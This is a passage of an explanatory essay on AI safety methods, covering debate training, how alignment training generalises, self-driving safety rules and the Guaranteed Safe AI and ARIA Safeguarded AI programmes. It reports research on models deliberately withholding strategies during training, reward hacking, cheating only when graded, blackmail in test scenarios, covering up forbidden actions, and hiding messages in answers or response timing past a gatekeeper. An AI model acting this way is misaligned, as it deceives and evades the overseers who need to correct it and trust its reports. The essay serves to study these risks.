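The debate theorem describes systems at equilibrium, but training may not reach equilibrium. It may get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. A model could also deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider the lack of a guarantee against it a major gap.

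One proposed check is to freeze the prover and continue training the estimator. If the prover's reward drops sharply, the two systems were not at equilibrium. If it stays the same, that is some evidence that they were. But the prover and estimator may be copies of the same model, and a model that holds back good strategies as a prover may also hold them back as an estimator.

Experiments give some support to debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), ordinary training with an AI judge eventually taught the models to exploit the judge, and the judge's accuracy collapsed. Debate training prevented the collapse, but accuracy levelled off below what training with checkable answers can reach. The experiment did not cover questions without checkable answers, for which developers would need debate most. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through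 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefit from debates in a way that weaker AI judges do not. If so, a weak imitation judge could undermine the safety case even if the human judges are good.

### How alignment training generalises

A system that behaves perfectly in training may behave differently elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI resisted the temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%.

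Training on cases like the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A very different dataset, in which the AI only advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement on the test with 1/28 of the training text and gave the best overall result on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

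So alignment training can generalise well, and the objection to the debate theorem should not rest on the assumption that it never does. But Kutasov and colleagues found by experiment which training generalises, and they do not fully understand why it works. They also say that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations. A new kind of situation is not exchangeable with the test cases, so even a score of 0% does not bound the error rate there.

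Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found training fixes for ten categories of misbehaviour without making the models less capable. The fixes improved the benchmarks they targeted, but in Kutasov and colleagues' first experiment, that kind of improvement did not carry over to the audits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, is less reassuring. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become less reliable for catching problems, because newer models can do more of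 their thinking without writing it down. That would make exploration hacking harder to detect.

Training can also produce bad behaviour that appears only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the prompt made clear that its work would be graded. If good behaviour can depend on grading in the same way, a system that learned to be honest while a judge graded it might be less honest when no judge is present.

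Buhl and colleagues try to avoid relying on generalisation. In their sketch, debate continues after deployment. A judge evaluates every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. This corrects gradual changes in behaviour, but only after the agent has acted. The method therefore suits only settings where a few bad actions do little damage, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous systems will probably not operate in such settings.

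## Assumptions about the world and about harm

A self-driving car can detect everything around it correctly and still crash if its maker has misjudged how hard the car ahead can brake. No proof about a network or its training data covers this assumption about braking, because it concerns other people and the physical world. Engineers can still express the assumption as a number and prove what follows from it.

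### A following distance with a proof

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars. The simplest rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0. Only the two speeds are measurements, and the other four symbols stand for assumptions:

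| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| v, w | Speeds of the rear car and the front car | Sensors, during the drive |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | Assumption about the maker's own machine |
| a | The most the rear car speeds up during that time | Assumption about the maker's own machine |
| b | The weakest braking the rear car will achieve | Assumption about its brakes, its tyres and the road |
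| B | The hardest braking the front car can achieve | Assumption about somebody else's car |

The first three terms add up to the greatest distance the rear car can travel before it stops. The last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. RSS assumes B is at least b, so once the gap begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars are at rest. Comparing the two stopping points is therefore enough to rule out an earlier collision.

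Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². The rule gives 7.5 + 0.25 + 25.6 − 14.1 ≈ 19.3 metres. If better tyres let the front car brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 2.8 metres less than the rule assumes, and the rear car hits it at about 19 km/h. The collision does not disprove the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

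Other RSS rules cover the distance to cars alongside, right of way and places with a poor view. Near a pedestrian, a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away even if it accelerates for its whole response time before braking. This rule also relies on an assumption about how far the pedestrian can move in the meantime.

RSS also defines harm. If all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. If a driver breaks them and hits a car that is following them, that driver is responsible under RSS. The guarantee is therefore that the car will not cause a collision, though its passengers might prefer a guarantee that it will not be in one. The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* presents driving as a concrete, near-term use of provable safety and leaves open whether the same approach could make AI safe in general.

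### What is reasonably foreseeable

A maker could avoid guessing B by assuming that the car ahead might stop instantly, as it would if it hit a parked lorry. In the example, this raises the distance from 19 to 33 metres. With cars 5 metres long, one lane could then carry about 1,400 cars an hour instead of 2,200. In other situations, the most cautious assumption would rule out driving altogether. An oncoming driver could swerve across a narrow road at any moment, and no manoeuvre would avoid the crash, so a usable rule has to ignore some things that people are physically able to do.

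IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this problem in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume a limit, such as the speed, acceleration and braking of other road users. A model for following another car, for example, must include a maximum for that car's braking. The standard does not set the number, so two makers can both comply while using different values of B. Somebody else, perhaps a regulator, has to decide whether 8 m/s² is enough.

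Once someone has chosen a value, they can test it against data. Suppose a manufacturer says that fewer than one emergency stop in 10,000 involves braking harder than 8 m/s². By the 3/n rule, 30,000 recorded stops with none above that figure would support the claim at 95% confidence, as long as the stops are representative. But they may not stay representative. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so putting the cars on the road could itself make the assumption false.

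### A world model, a specification and a verifier

RSS combines a model of how cars move, a definition of what must not happen, and a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same combination for advanced AI and call it Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
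- A **verifier** provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model is necessary because most harm depends on more than the output. The same advice about a medicine can be harmless for one patient and fatal for another, so a specification that covers only the text of the advice cannot distinguish the two cases.

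The definition adds two demanding conditions. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every potential future effect that matters to the specification. A verifier can't check either condition, because it only compares the AI system with the model and the specification that people give it.

The AI system can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, writes in a comment on a later essay that the AI must deliver each solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple gatekeeper program lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. This avoids the main difficulty of verifying large networks, because the proof is about the solution and not the billions of weights that produced it.

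Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, or causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics |
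| Specification | None | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, or formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Detailed formal rules, and finally a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | None | Ad hoc tests, or an automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

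The scale for world models has one further level, at which engineers need no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A program that factorises numbers can have this guarantee, because multiplying the factors shows whether they are right, wherever the program runs.

A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. But engineers can use different levels for different parts of one system, such as a strict model of the sensors and a much looser one of the people nearby.

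### Models that leave things open

Nobody can build an exact model of a person waiting at the kerb, because it would have to predict whether they will step into the road. There are several ways to do without one. Suppose that, if the person steps out, the delivery robot hits them one time in 500 (an invented figure).

In a probabilistic model, engineers might assume that people step out 1% of the time, which gives a collision risk of 1 in 50,000 for each person the robot passes. That risk estimate is only as accurate as the 1% figure. With a set of probabilities, they assume only that the figure lies between 0.5% and 3%. The proof has to hold for every value in that range, so the guaranteed limit on the risk is about 1 in 17,000. With a worst-case set, they assume that the person may step out or stay, but nothing about how likely each action is. The proof has to cover both actions, so the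 limit is 1 in 500.

Each step from the exact model to the worst case removes an assumption, but also weakens the guarantee or forces the robot to slow down. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend worst-case sets for human behaviour in particular, because a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible to build. The set still has to contain whatever the person does, so one that lists only walking and standing does not cover somebody who falls off a bicycle.

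The paper also shows how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model errs with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system with a perfect proof stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The value of ε has to come from data or expert judgement, so the uncertainty about the model remains in that one number.

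One of the paper's arguments for optimism is that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. People might also be unable to audit the AI's understanding of the world.

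### Four objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson set out the case against the approach in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Proofs are about models, and a model is not the world.
2. Predicting a real system requires detailed data about its initial state, which nobody can collect.
3. The most serious AI threats involve people, living bodies and open environments, which are too complex to model in time.
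4. Nobody can check that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.
5. So proofs will not provide strong guarantees against those threats in the near term.

Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers each premise.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but the guarantee did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model does not have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is vague, but a proof can rely on it if it is true.

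This answers the complaint that models are imprecise, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a particular model is sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three additional springs. The simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most human opponents, but Ammann notes that its error has no certified limit. The robot is therefore evidence that useful simplifications exist, but not that sound ones do.

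Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the drafting workshop for the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, goes further in a comment on Ammann's reply, calling "risible" the claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative. Hatfield-Dodds also finds it odd that Ammann wants to monitor the system in service for departures from the model, since a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That objection works only against an unconditional guarantee, because monitoring can reveal when an assumption behind a conditional guarantee no longer holds.

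A model can also be too cautious to be useful. A comment on the forum page for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that writes software. If the world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with an unknown security hole, a cautious verifier will never allow any code to run.

**Initial conditions.** Ammann's answer here is the stronger one. A safety proof needs only a limit on the starting conditions, not the exact values that an exact prediction would require. The emergency-braking argument, for example, worked for any speed up to 15 m/s. But limits help only if the system has some stability. If an error doubles every second, an uncertainty of one millimetre grows to about a metre in 10 seconds and a kilometre in 20, and the proof can rule out almost nothing. Ammann acknowledges this and restricts the approach to well-understood domains that chaotic behaviour does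 not dominate.

Dickson doubts that anyone will prove a drone harmless or a chatbot truthful. Ammann agrees about chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Ammann also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and proposes electricity grids, supply chains and critical software instead. Securing these would make it harder for criminals or a rogue AI to cause large-scale damage.

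Even in these domains, a capable AI might hide a message in a solution to influence whoever reads it. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, however. Choosing among 1,024 acceptable designs can convey 10 bits, so Ammann would also accept a cap on the number of bits. Another commenter points out that an AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer.

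Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann's list of exclusions makes the claim of feasibility more credible but the claim of necessity harder to defend, because protecting the power grid, though worthwhile, does not make a persuasive chatbot safe.

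The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to speed up proofs, but argued that modelling and specification are the harder work. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with those as well, by suggesting parts of a model and finding counterexamples. AI now writes long machine-checked proofs, which fits both forecasts but does not show that AI can supply a sound model of a city street.

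Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the chips and wires in a device match the ones in its proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication combined with tamper-resistant hardware. This works well for software, because a file's cryptographic fingerprint changes if a single weight in the file changes. Nothing similar exists for a brake disc, which wears down after the factory has certified it. In 2026, Ammann still lists as an open challenge, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, how to give someone who did not produce a proof good reason to trust that it belongs to the system.

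Dickson's first premise is therefore true but less damaging than it seems, and the second is false for many systems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the third premise and whether the domains that can be modelled soundly are important enough to justify the effort.

### Provable safety modulo assumptions

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of what one does not know. He suggests continuing the research but renaming it "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they can shrink them. The essay on self-driving cars has the phrase in its title.

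Some assumptions can be shrunk in an exact sense, by replacing an assumption A with a weaker assumption A′, where A implies A′ but A′ does not imply A. For example, "the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s²" is weaker than "the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²". A proof that needs only the weaker assumption is an advance, although in the RSS example it requires 2.8 metres of extra distance between the cars. The developers of seL4 made this kind of progress when they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

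Many assumptions cannot be ranked in this way. A manufacturer that adds a laser scanner may no longer have to assume that the camera works in the dark, but must now assume that the scanner works in fog. Neither assumption implies the other, so only evidence about darkness and fog can show which safety argument is better. Counting assumptions would not help, because joining ten of them with "and" produces a single assumption.

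Dietterich's measure also needs the condition that the safety claim stays the same. Otherwise, a carmaker could drop every assumption about pedestrians by promising only that the car will not hit other cars.

### A machine that refuses every item on a list

DNA synthesisers build genetic material to order, and some sequences would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Dalrymple and colleagues name synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an early goal that needs no complicated specification. If L is the list of forbidden sequences, the specification is

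for every order s: if s is in L, the machine does not make s

This is an ordinary property of a program and its hardware, and existing methods can prove it for the program. The claim people care about is different: the machine does not make anything dangerous. If D is the set of dangerous sequences, that claim needs another premise:

every sequence in D is also in L

No proof about the machine supports the premise that the list is complete. Checking every possibility is infeasible, since there are about 10⁶⁰² different sequences of 1,000 letters. A mathematical proof would require a formal definition of D, which biologists do not have.

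Dickson's critique is right that a certificate calling this machine "provably safe" would be misleading, and the owner might relax other precautions because of it. But if the hardware matches the proof, an attacker can no longer exploit a bug that makes the machine ignore the list, and instead needs a dangerous sequence that the list omits. Experts can then concentrate on the list, which they can extend without proving anything new about the machine.

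Omohundro proposes to reverse the list. A biosafety board would approve safe sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else.

| | Forbidden list | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | The machine makes nothing on the list | The machine makes nothing off the list |
| What remains an assumption | The list contains every dangerous sequence | Every sequence on the list is safe |
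| If the experts overlook a sequence | The machine will make it, even if it is dangerous | The machine refuses it, even if it is useful |

The approved list replaces an assumption about all possible sequences with a finite number of judgements. Each judgement can still be wrong, and the board also has to consider what customers might do with approved material. The list disadvantages researchers, because their new sequences cannot yet be on it.

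Ammann suggests a rule instead of a list. Dickson had argued that only a simulation of an entire human body could predict the effect of a new virus. Ammann replies that we could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This rule is a sound overapproximation if the biology is right, though Ammann says it would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is beyond present capabilities, and it covers only infection of people, so a virus that destroys crops would pass.

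All three designs also assume that the customer has no access to an unprotected machine. A proof cannot make this true because it depends on the market, though laws can change the market.

### An AI system that must cause no harm

People can at least write the list for a synthesiser, but "never cause harm" is much harder to turn into a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. The specification would also need a definition of "cause". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but have not agreed on them.

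Ammann's programme plan mentions one candidate, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ

A verifier can use this formula once someone supplies a world model, a list of harmful outcomes and a value for δ. A few invented cases show what the formula would permit.

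Suppose a medical system recommends an operation that 2% of patients do not survive, for a disease that kills 30% of patients who don't have the operation. The difference is −28 percentage points, so the recommendation easily passes. But some of the patients who die in surgery might have survived the disease, and their families could reasonably say that the operation harmed them. Such patients make up between 0 and 2% of all patients. Comparing the two death rates cannot narrow that range, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the operation.

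Using "doing nothing" as the baseline for harm also causes problems. An alarm that never sounds is no worse than no alarm, so it satisfies the formula even if people die in a fire. For an autopilot in mid-flight, doing nothing could mean releasing the controls and crashing, so almost any flight would count as harmless by comparison, even one that injures half the passengers.

Two systems can also both meet the specification even though their actions cause harm. Suppose both signal a dam to open its gates at the same moment, and either signal would have been enough to flood the valley. The valley would still have flooded if only one system had sent the signal, so neither system made a difference by the specification's test.

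Finally, harm can accumulate even when the limit for each action is small. With δ at one in a million per action, a system that performs a billion actions a day could cause up to 1,000 additional harmful outcomes daily without exceeding the limit for any single action.

Engineers can repair each of these faults, for instance by choosing a different baseline for autopilots or limiting the total over a year. But they cannot prove that the repaired formula has no other faults, because there is no agreed definition of harm to compare it with. The specification for a pedestrian detector had the same problem.

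A system could satisfy a measurable substitute for harm without reducing the harm itself. If the specification counts only user complaints, for example, a system could meet it by discouraging complaints. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to prevent a system that is good at planning from exploiting its errors.

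Learning the specification from human choices does not avoid the difficulty either. The paper notes that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences. Using several definitions of harm at once is safer, because an action must satisfy all of them, but this can rule out every option. For example, if the best available treatment is an operation that might kill the patient, a rule against any action that might kill the patient forbids operating, and a rule against withholding the best available treatment forbids refusing to operate.

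The most promising approach is to avoid defining harm in general. Ammann would specify the states a particular system must avoid, rather than try to capture human preferences as a whole. For a chemical plant, these might be certain temperatures and pressures. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but a collision between a car and a person has a fairly clear physical definition. These specifications leave out many harms, such as invasions of privacy, but people can read them and see what they omit.

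AI can help find omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one matches their judgement. Each case can refute a definition. A long search that finds no more cases is the same kind of evidence as a long series of passed tests. The people who would bear the risk still have to decide how much of it to accept.

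The critics and the advocates disagree less about this case than their exchange suggests. Dickson thinks general harmlessness cannot be proved, and Ammann does not propose trying to prove it.

### What ARIA did with its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, was the programme's first director. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

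ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single grant of £18 million for the machine learning part of the plan, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA then abandoned the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. General models would probably acquire the skills needed for the programme's tools anyway, so he saw much less value in a special team to train AI for them. According to Ammann's plan, the £18 million went to the tools themselves.

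These tools include a language for writing world models, specifications and certificates, a platform where many AI agents can work on proofs in parallel, and ways for people to review the results. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theoretical work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the language. The language has to represent several kinds of uncertainty so that models can soundly overapproximate real systems.

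ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain such a model, a gatekeeper around some copies offers limited protection. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

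The new plan, from May 2026, makes cybersecurity the first focus. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat. The choice might also look like a concession to Dickson, since software needs a much smaller world model than a hospital or a road. The plan lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, so the programme will first be judged in the domain where critics already expected formal methods to work.

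Dalrymple's leading example in the interview is a verified firewall for connections such as the one between a power station and its control centre. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. A proof could establish that the firewall passes on only messages with a valid key, but the firewall would still pass on messages from an attacker who had stolen the key.

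According to Ammann's plan, as AI produces more of the code and the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A checker can verify the proofs, but people still have to review the specification and the assumptions. The plan therefore includes tools that search for hidden assumptions and present edge cases to human reviewers.

There is some evidence that the approach can work in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

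ARIA opened its first call for cybersecurity teams in May 2026. The call offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds a verified product and £2–3 million to a team that attacks the products, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that a second call, for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", opened in September. The attackers are as important as the proofs because they can look for real attacks that the stated threat model leaves out.

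Applicants to the second call were due to hear by 30 November 2026, and no results from either call are publicly known yet. The programme's physical applications have produced some groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers, and the cybersecurity teams are now the most likely to provide one.
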